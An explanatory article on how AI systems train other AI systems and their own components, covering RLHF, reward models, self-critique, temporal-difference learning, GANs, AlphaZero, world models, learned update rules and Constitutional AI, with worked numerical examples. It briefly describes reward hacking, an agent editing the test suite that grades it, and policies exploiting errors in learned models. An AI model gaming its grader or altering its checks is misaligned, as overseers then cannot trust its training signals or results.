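# How AI Systems Train Other AI Systems and Their Own Parts

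## What does it mean for machines to train machines?

In machine learning, training means that a computer program adjusts itself until its outputs meet some standard. For most of the field's history, people supplied that standard by labelling pictures, writing example answers or grading results. Developers now hand much of this work to machines. One model writes examples for another to copy, or grades another's answers. An ordinary program can check a sum, and occasionally a model writes the checking program too.

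### How a model learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. It takes a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30,000 numbers, and has to turn it into a single number, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and training means changing the parameters until the loss is small. Hanada keeps some pictures back as a test set, because a network could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising. The procedure assumes "that the answer is given by someone", as Hanada notes, but the answer need not come from a person.

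The basic operation in training is the gradient step. For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might predict y = θx. If θ is 1, x is 2 and the right answer is 6, the model predicts 2, and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The gradient, meaning the slope of the loss as θ changes, is −16, so raising θ lowers the loss. A gradient step moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.05, θ goes from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large language model repeats the same kind of step many times, adjusting billions of parameters at once.

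Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The loss is low when the model gave that token a high probability, so minimizing the loss applies the maximum likelihood method. Hanada introduces this method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. A heads probability of 0.85 makes that outcome more likely than any other value does, so 0.85 is the estimate.

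Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset, typically questions paired with good answers from paid writers. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's limits to uneven data and the difficulty of conveying finer preferences through examples alone.

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, learns from numerical rewards and doesn't need example answers. After it produces an output and receives a reward, an update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Rewards, labels, examples and corrections are all training signals, information that guides how a learning system changes.

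### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. No one knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing the hand-written reward function with a learned model of preferences.

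The standard recipe, around which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is organised, starts from a fine-tuned model. People see two of its answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, the score r. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

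P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people choose A is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices people made. Finally, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since a policy trained on the score alone can end up producing strange text that the reward model overrates.

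Training on preference judgements can produce large gains. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is a little misleading, because a machine delivers most of the feedback that reaches the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people compare 50,000 pairs of answers and the policy then writes a million answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores all million, and no person has to read any of them. People still matter a great deal, because their comparisons determine what the reward model learns. Direct preference optimisation is one exception, because it trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. If people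 made those comparisons, the feedback still comes from them.

### Propose, correct, update

These methods share a three-step loop. A proposer produces attempts, a checker evaluates them, and an update changes the proposer so that its next attempts differ.

Consider a policy that has to multiply 17 by 24. It makes five attempts, each with its working:

- 340 + 68 = 408
- 340 + 58 = 398
- 350 + 58 = 408
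- 340 + 78 = 418
- 340 + 64 = 404

A small program compares each result with the known answer, 408, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.4. A common kind of update subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct attempt counts +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4, and then adjusts the parameters to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. In a toy policy with a single parameter (the log-odds of answering correctly) and a step size of 1, one such update raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to about 46%. A real model uses the same parameters for other problems, so practice on this product may help with 17 × 26 or harm something unrelated.

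If all five attempts had failed, or all five had succeeded, every reward would have equalled the average and the parameters would not have changed. This form of the loop needs a mix of successes and failures, and it cannot reward an answer that the policy never produces.

The trainer can also fine-tune the model on its correct attempts, or pair a correct attempt with a wrong one and train the model to prefer the correct one. All of these methods count as training because their effect persists. Tayal and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish training from a remark such as "Step 3 has an error", which can redirect a model in the middle of a task without changing its parameters. Their example is a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task by itself. It writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch. This process improves only the patch,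 but the agent itself changes if developers later fine-tune it on its successes and failures.

### Who does the checking

An outside check gives a verdict that the system being trained cannot alter. Examples are the rules of chess, a program that verifies formal proofs, and the stored answer 408. Such a check needs few resources per verdict once it exists, but someone has to build and run it, and many tasks have none. A check can also miss errors in what it doesn't examine. In the third attempt above, 17 × 20 came out as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the program gives the attempt full reward. A test suite likewise misses errors its tests don't cover, and it stops being an outside check if the agent being trained can edit it. Tayal and colleagues add that a model may get an accurate error message and still mistake the cause.

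A person can judge things that no one has a formula for, and would notice the 350 if she read the working. Her time is the main cost. People also disagree and get tired, and annotators who are alike can pass their shared biases on to the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a section on annotator disagreement and ambiguous preferences.

Another model can grade answers far more cheaply than a person, and at a scale no staff of annotators could match. The grader may be a reward model, or a judge model that grades in words, as in Constitutional AI, where a model evaluates answers against written principles. Training on such verdicts is called AI feedback. But the grader makes errors, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. According to the evidence Tayal and colleagues review, models that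 criticise each other's work need to be truly different, because their agreement is redundant where they share a bias, and current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

The remaining candidate is the learner itself. This requires no second model, and checking is sometimes easier than solving: dividing 398 by 17 leaves a remainder, which shows that the second attempt is wrong. But if the policy consistently computes 17 × 4 as 58 and checks 398 by redoing the multiplication, it will get 398 again and approve it. This circularity is the main objection to self-critique. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. Internal feedback also cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Self-critique can still work in some cases. Tayal and colleagues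 also cite an agent that solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, by reflecting in writing on its own attempts. Programming is a favourable case, though, because faulty code often fails visibly when it runs.

Real systems mix these. A reward model learns from people's judgements, and people write most test suites. Understanding any checker therefore requires knowing both what gives the verdict and where its standard came from.

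### Turing, Popper and Campbell

The idea of teaching a machine by correction predates the machines that could use it. Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He defined reward and punishment without reference to feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely to. This is very nearly the update in the multiplication example. He had tried this on one child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

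Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey little information. If they are the only channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Five right-or-wrong verdicts on 17 × 24 carry at most five bits, whereas a worked solution shows the steps, such as 17 × 4 = 68. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as instructions in a language. In today's systems, pretraining and worked examples provide such channels, and reinforcement learning is used in addition. Turing added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, as is anyone who trains a network with billions of parameters.

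The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the loop its most general form in 1960, in a text reprinted in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). He held that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to introduce variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve what was selected. These closely match the loop's propose, correct and update steps. Campbell also explained how shortcuts can replace direct trials. An animal that can see does not have to find every obstacle by bumping into it, and its eyes are themselves a result of earlier trials. A reward model is a shortcut in this sense because it replaces asking a person and is built from people's earlier answers.

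Campbell insisted that the variation is blind, and the comparison fits less well here. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings of the word. Variation may be random, with all variants equally likely; undirected, so that what makes a variant succeed has no influence on whether it arises; or merely unjustified, so that nobody knows beforehand whether it will prove worthwhile. She argues that scientists' hypotheses are blind only in the last and weakest sense, because a scientist aims at the problem. A language model's attempts are clearly not random either, since the policy above was right 40% of the time and a random three-digit number would be right once in 900. It is harder to say whether the attempts are directed, because Kronfeldner distinguishes direction by present conditions from bias left by past selection, and much of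 what steers a model's attempts toward the problem comes from past training. Either way, what the loop can find depends heavily on what earlier training has made likely.

Karl Popper's account of science partly resembles training, with bold conjectures in place of attempts and refutation in place of correction. In his lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) held that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and that a genuine test is an attempt to refute the theory. A training update usually strengthens whatever the checker approves, without searching for cases in which an approved answer would fail. The attempt that reached 408 through 350 and 58 gains as much as the sound one, whereas a Popperian critic would have examined the working. Trainers can build a checker that looks for faults, but they have to choose to do so. In both Popper's account and training,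 approval is worthless if nothing could have prevented it. Popper made this complaint about theories that fit every possible case, and a checker that passes all five attempts leaves the policy unchanged.

### Data, grades and design

"Machines training machines" can mean that a model supplies the training data, supplies the grades, or designs the training. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

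In the multiplication example, a stronger model might supply the data by writing out ten thousand worked solutions for a weaker one to imitate, though a person may still have picked every problem and approved every solution. Or a judge model might score the five attempts, replacing the stored answer, while people still choose the problems and the update rule. Ordinary RLHF works this way, with a model grading outputs within a procedure that people designed.

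Design means deciding which problems to set, what counts as success and how much each grade should change the parameters. Turing kept this separate from teaching. His experimenter builds one child machine, sees how well it learns, then builds another, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection in evolution. A model that takes over some of that judgement is doing a different kind of work from grading sums. Eureka, a 2024 system that Tayal and colleagues describe, does this in a modest way. A language model writes the program that computes the reward, reads summaries of how the training went, and rewrites the program. The program still has to reflect an intention that someone stated in ordinary language, and it can compile and run without doing so. AI agents that run whole training jobs take over more of the judgement than Eureka does.

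## How does one part of a system train another part?

Many learning systems contain both a part that chooses actions and a part that evaluates them, so the evaluator does not have to be a separate model. Often both parts learn at the same time. In a game, the evaluator can correct each move, while the final result provides only one signal for all the moves together. However, the evaluations start out wrong and have to improve along with the choices they correct.

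### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as mobility. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time, replaced weak ones with others from the list, and set the weights itself.

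The program could score a position by applying the formula directly, or it could look ahead, assume that both sides would choose the best moves by its own scoring, and use the score of the final position. The look-ahead score is usually more accurate, because captures have had time to play out. Samuel therefore had the program adjust the formula to bring its direct scores closer to the look-ahead scores. After each move, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the look-ahead score of the current one. If the new score was higher, the formula had underrated the earlier position, so the program gave more weight to terms that had counted in that position's favour and less to terms that had counted against it.

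The program practised against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. After Alpha lost three times, the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, in case Alpha was stuck.

The two scores can agree and both be wrong. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a formula that counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly with its own look-ahead. He prevented this by including a term, which the program could not alter, for the advantage in pieces. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He also kept the rules and the list of terms fixed. The outside checks were the rules, games against people, and a comparison of the program's choices with those of masters in recorded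 games.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point. After several repairs, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula during some of the tests. He rated the program a better-than-average player and said it could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of machine play.

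### Learning a guess from a later guess

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, puts Samuel's idea into a single rule. V(s) is the current estimate of the total future reward from state s. The system acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Then

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α is the step size, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, usually written δ.

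Suppose V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.8, and the system moves from A to B without a reward. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and V(A) rises by 0.03 to 0.53. The outcome of the game is still unknown. The estimate for A changed only because the estimate for B was higher.

Researchers call it bootstrapping when a system learns one guess from another of its own guesses. This can work because the later guess comes after a real step and includes any real reward received on the way. At the end of the game, the result is known and no guess is needed. If B leads straight to a win worth 1, the error there is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and V(B) becomes 0.82. The next visit to A then has a slightly better target, and in this way real results spread backwards one step per visit.

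Gerald Tesauro at IBM extended the method beyond Samuel's hand-written terms, using a form of it to train a neural network called TD-Gammon. By 1993, TD-Gammon had played 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself and ranked just below the best human players. Expert players adopted some of its unusual opening moves.

### The critic trains the actor

A value estimate does not choose anything. An actor-critic system adds a policy, the actor, and uses the critic's error to train it. If an action led somewhere better than the critic had predicted, δ is positive and the update makes that action more likely in that state. If it led somewhere worse, δ is negative and the action becomes less likely. In symbols, the actor's parameters move by

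step size × δ × (gradient of log π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gives to action a in state s.

In the example above, the move from A to B had an error of 0.3. Suppose the actor had two possible actions in A, each with a probability of 50%, controlled by one parameter, the log-odds of the action it took. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the log-odds rise by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This raises the probability of repeating the action from 50% to about 54%. The system uses the same error to update both the critic's estimate and the actor's probabilities.

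In the multiplication example, the update compared each reward with the average of five attempts. A critic replaces that average with a prediction for each state, so a single attempt is enough. Some versions wait for more rewards before computing the error. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes one such agent, which uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 board. One network outputs both the action probabilities and the value estimate, and training weights each action by the return minus that estimate. People set the rewards: 1 for a red tile, −1 for a blue one, 10 for the last red tile and −2 for choosing a tile already uncovered. These rewards are also the outside check, since the critic can predict them but not change them.

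### When the values diverge

Bootstrapping can fail when a network replaces a table of values, because changing one estimate changes others. A standard textbook example has two states and a single parameter w. The network's estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The system trains only on the move from the first state to the second, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The error is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w, so each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, each update raises the first state's estimate but raises its target by more, so the error keeps growing and w passes 100 within 50 updates.

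Samuel had run into a milder form of this problem. His first version compared new scores with old ones computed before the latest change to the formula, and the coefficients oscillated, as an electrical circuit does when its feedback is delayed. He fixed this by recomputing the saved score after each change.

The usual modern fix is a target network, a copy of the value network that stays frozen for a while and supplies the targets. The best-known case is DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned Atari games from screen images. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to NS-SHAFT Game Signal Control* reports that DeepMind added a target network in 2015 to counter unstable values, and that the game scores improved. In the two-state example, a frozen copy slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because w still nearly doubles each time the copy is updated. Training on the second state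 as well, where the game ends with no reward, stops the growth, because that update multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the increase. A system is therefore safer when it trains on states in proportion to how often its own policy visits them.

### Generative adversarial networks

The critic passes a single number to the actor. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the evaluating part passes on much more. A generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as a picture, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. The generator doesn't assign probabilities to the pictures it produces, so it can't be trained by maximum likelihood. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents the discriminator as a way to fill this gap by learning to compare real and generated samples.

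*Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) states the objective as

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average runs over real pictures x and the second over generated ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the first term rewards the discriminator for rating real samples as probably real, and the second for rating generated samples as probably not real. The generator tries to have its samples rated as probably real. If the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on every sample, the total is 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. Training alternates gradient steps between the two networks. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015) gives the theoretical result that, against the best possible discriminator, the best generator is one whose outputs have exactly the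 same distribution as the data.

The generator's step uses the chain rule. In a simple example, a "picture" is one number, the generator currently produces x = 1, and the discriminator computes D(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(x − 2)), which rates larger numbers as more likely to be real. D(1) is about 0.27. The discriminator's parameters stay fixed for this step. The generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to x is −D, or −0.27, so the step should raise x. If the generator's parameter simply shifts x, a step of size 1 moves x to 1.27, where D is about 0.32. For a full picture of 30,000 numbers, the same calculation gives the generator a direction in which to change each number, although it never receives a real picture. These directions carry far more information than the reward and punishment that Turing found meagre.

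This feedback becomes very weak when the discriminator is too good. If D is 0.01, the slope is only −0.01, so the generator barely changes when it has the most to learn. The common fix is to train the generator to raise log D instead, which gives a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

Loss of variety, known as mode collapse, is harder to fix. The discriminator scores pictures one at a time, so a generator that produces only one convincing dog can score well, even if half the real pictures show cats. The discriminator eventually learns to classify that dog as fake, the generator switches to a cat, and the cycle can continue without settling. *Generative Adversarial Parallelization* notes that gradient training is guaranteed to converge when the objective is convex (bowl-shaped), and that the objective is not convex with neural networks. A standard remedy is to let the discriminator compare whole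 batches, since a batch of identical dogs is easy to recognise as fake. Another is to drop the learned discriminator and minimise a fixed measure of the distance between two sets of samples, such as the maximum mean discrepancy in the 2015 paper's title.

In a generative adversarial network, people choose the real pictures, the two networks and the training objective. The real pictures are the only outside check on the generator, and they influence it through a discriminator that is still learning. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the generated pictures are good, so developers also have to inspect them or measure their quality separately.

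### AlphaZero

In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They returned to Samuel's scheme but replaced his formula with a large neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

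The network's first choice is often poor, so AlphaZero searches before it moves. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that have a high probability from the network, have scored well so far or have been tried in few simulations. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages of the moves that led there. If a move looks good at first but allows a strong reply, the search tries it less often after finding the reply. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own probabilities, p.

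AlphaZero then plays a move according to π and continues against itself until the game ends with a result z. For every position in the game, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the predicted value toward the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters. For example, the network might give two moves 40% and 60% where the search gives them 70% and 30%, and predict 0.2 in a game that it goes on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 0.79 and would fall to 0.61, its minimum, if the network matched the search. After training, the network proposes better moves, so the next search starts from those and improves on them again.

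Samuel's program learned its coefficients mainly from its own later scores. AlphaZero learns its values from the results of finished games, so errors in v cannot reinforce themselves as they did in the two-state example. It does learn its move probabilities from its own search, but that search uses the real rules of the game.

In 2017 Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate them. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It won 90 of 100 games of shogi (Japanese chess) against the program Elmo, and 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind system. Chess players objected that Stockfish had run with a fixed minute per move and little memory. In 2018 the team published a 1,000-game match that addressed much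 of this objection. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

People gave AlphaZero the rules, the search procedure and the network design, but no example games. The rules provided an outside check on the network, because they determine who has won regardless of what it predicts. In chess they apply to any position the players reach, but language models that set problems for themselves often have no equivalent check.

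### Training inside a learned world model

Most tasks don't come with rules that a program can use to simulate what happens next. A robot cannot look up what happens if it pushes a cup, and trying everything out is slow and sometimes dangerous. In place of such rules, the Dreamer systems learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and train the policy on its predictions.

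*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Its world model compresses each observation into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The model then simulates 16 steps from a state in its stored experience, with the actor picking the actions. The critic learns to predict the return, and the actor learns to increase it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and storing new experience.

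The target for the critic extends the temporal-difference rule. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives,

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}],

where r_t is now a predicted reward. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary one-step target. With λ = 1 it adds up predicted rewards to the end of the imagined sequence and uses the critic only for what lies beyond. The critic matters a great deal here. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, and if rewards arrive evenly, the first 16 steps hold only about 5% of the discounted total. The other 95% is the critic's guess. To keep the guesses stable, DreamerV3 also pulls the critic toward the outputs of a slowly moving average of its own past parameters, a relative of the target network.

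Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one set of settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and mazes, and found that it outperformed methods specialised for those tasks. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a staged sequence of easier tasks. The model keeps training on observations and rewards from the real environment, which provide a constant outside check on it.

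Dreamer 4 has no contact with the real environment during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on recorded Minecraft video. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded players and a reward predictor on the recorded rewards. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 also outperformed OpenAI's earlier agent of this kind with a hundredth of the data. People determined the recordings, tasks and reward labels, and the real game was used only for the final test.

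A policy in such a model cannot distinguish a good strategy from one that works only because the model is wrong. Training raises the predicted return, so it favours any action whose result the model overrates. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model bias or model exploitation, and it is closely related to over-optimising a learned reward. Errors also build up over longer sequences. If a model had an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, about 85% of 16-step sequences would be free of errors, but fewer than one in a million 1,400-step sequences would be.

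*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) tested imagined episodes of 1,400 steps in a battle game with ten heroes. A policy trained only in the learned model won no real games, and nothing inside the model revealed the problem. To fix this, the researchers retrained the world model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model in the situations the policy now reached. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new candidate won in fresh real games. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty, with a frozen copy of its imitating policy as the reference.

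Robotics researchers use a similar fix. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds an updated robot policy's new attempts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that judging a policy trained in imagination still takes real or held-out interaction, which any claim of efficiency should count. A world model can greatly reduce the need for real experience, but a long imagined run without any real experience is poor evidence that a policy works.

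### Learning rules that are themselves learned

In every system described so far, people wrote the update rule. Researchers had spent years finding the existing rules by hand, so Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a machine could find one from data. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further with DiscoRL, published in *Nature*.

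DiscoRL replaces the hand-written loss function with a second network, the meta-network. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets, and the agent's own network is updated toward them. Some of these predictions have no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can use them in ways no researcher planned. The meta-network starts out random, and its targets are useless at first. Many agents then learn from its targets in different games, and the training process measures how well they play and adjusts the meta-network in ways that would have improved their play.

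That adjustment again relies on the chain rule. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ = 1, and the learned rule adds η × 0.5 to it, where η is the rule's own parameter. With η = 0.2, θ becomes 1.1. If the agent's score rises by 2 for each unit of θ, raising η by one unit would add 0.5 to θ and 1 to the score, so the outer training increases η. DiscoRL does this for a whole network over many successive updates, which takes a lot of computation. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, discovering the final rule took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's processor cores.

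Oh and colleagues first trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those families to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks, and that it improved with more numerous and varied training games.

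Independent tests have had more mixed results. Gaspard used Disco103 to train small agents on six tasks, with five agents per task and 4 million steps each. The Disco103 agents beat DQN on Qbert (874 points to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389) but lost on the other four tasks, including a lunar landing task (94 to 188). They were much smaller than the agents in the original work and read the games' memory instead of the screen. They also chose moves at random from their policies, while DQN always played its highest-valued move. Given these differences, the results don't refute the *Nature* claims, but they show that the rule isn't better everywhere.

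Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined how Disco103 uses its memory, the internal state that the rule carries from one update to the next. In a simple catching game, Disco103 coped with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal size. When Luo reset the memory after every update, it no longer coped with rewards below the normal size. Luo also tested how well Disco103 and DQN recovered after the effect of the actions was reversed. DQN did slightly better when both stored the same amount of old experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover better in a comparison where DQN stored more.

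Tuning may also explain less of Disco103's behaviour than one would expect. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent method, in tasks where an agent's partners also adapt. Searching nine combinations of settings over 432 runs barely improved Disco103. The paper concludes that Disco103 behaves differently because of the rule itself, although the search rules out only the settings it tested.

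People still choose DiscoRL's training games and their scoring, the form of the meta-network, and the goal of a higher score. They check the rule by its score in games not used to discover it. In his own experiment, Gaspard tried to remove one of these human choices by replacing the training games with 16 environments made from random neural networks. After about 225 million steps, the resulting rule trained agents better than its untrained version did in all 26 games he tested. DQN still beat it on all six human-designed games. Because Gaspard ran discovery only once, with far less computing than DiscoRL had, the results don't show whether the cause was a poor choice of training environments or too little training.

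## How does a model learn from another model's judgements?

A game ends with a result, which corrects even a badly trained critic. Most requests to an assistant have no such result, and there is no rule for determining which of two replies to a worried patient is better. Developers instead rely on judgements, which people originally made but which other language models have increasingly made since 2022. The method for using these judgements in training has changed little.

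### From comparisons to a score

With the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF shortens to

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

If answer a scores 1.1 higher than the other answer, the prediction is that a judge will choose it about 75% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 3.1 and 2 give the same result as 1.1 and 0. A high score alone therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good.

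The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice, whether the judge is a person or a model. If the reward model predicted 75% for a and the judge chose a, the update raises the difference between the two answers' scores with a strength of 0.25. If the judge chose b, the update lowers the difference with a strength of 0.75. These updates cancel out when a wins three times as often as b, so the difference settles at about 1.1. The reward model therefore learns how often judges prefer one answer to the other, but not their reasons.

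### The penalty for moving away

The policy then trains on the scores. In the usual form, it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did costs it 2.3β, since log 10 is about 2.3. The developer chooses β.

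The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores 1.1 higher, the best policy with β = 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of that answer are about 60,000 to 1.

The penalty matters most for strange answers. Suppose the starting model gives one ordinary answer almost every time and a piece of nonsense once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores the nonsense 1.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the nonsense about 6% of the time. With β = 0.05, it produces the nonsense almost every time. The reward model is likely to make such mistakes because it learned from comparisons of fairly normal answers. But the penalty also holds back good answers that the starting model rarely gave.

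Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the same equation for the reward, which gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The preference formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The trainer can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the formula in place of the scores.

### One prompt through Constitutional AI

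*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept this method but replaced the human judges only for deciding which of two answers was less harmful. The team, at Anthropic, started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. When one example prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model agreed and recommended an app that it had made up.

The researchers then added an instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking and mentioned legal trouble. They made a training example by pairing this revision with the original prompt, leaving out the bad answer and the critique. They ran four rounds of critique and revision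 on each prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

The critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques written by their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning more visible.

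In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. For the wifi prompt, one might refuse flatly, and the other might refuse, explain why and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and one principle, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers then read the probability the feedback model gives each letter. If it gives 60% to (B) and 20% to (A), they rescale the two to sum to 100%, so the label is 75% for (B), and the reward model should learn to score (B) 1.1 higher than (A). Training then proceeds exactly as in RLHF.

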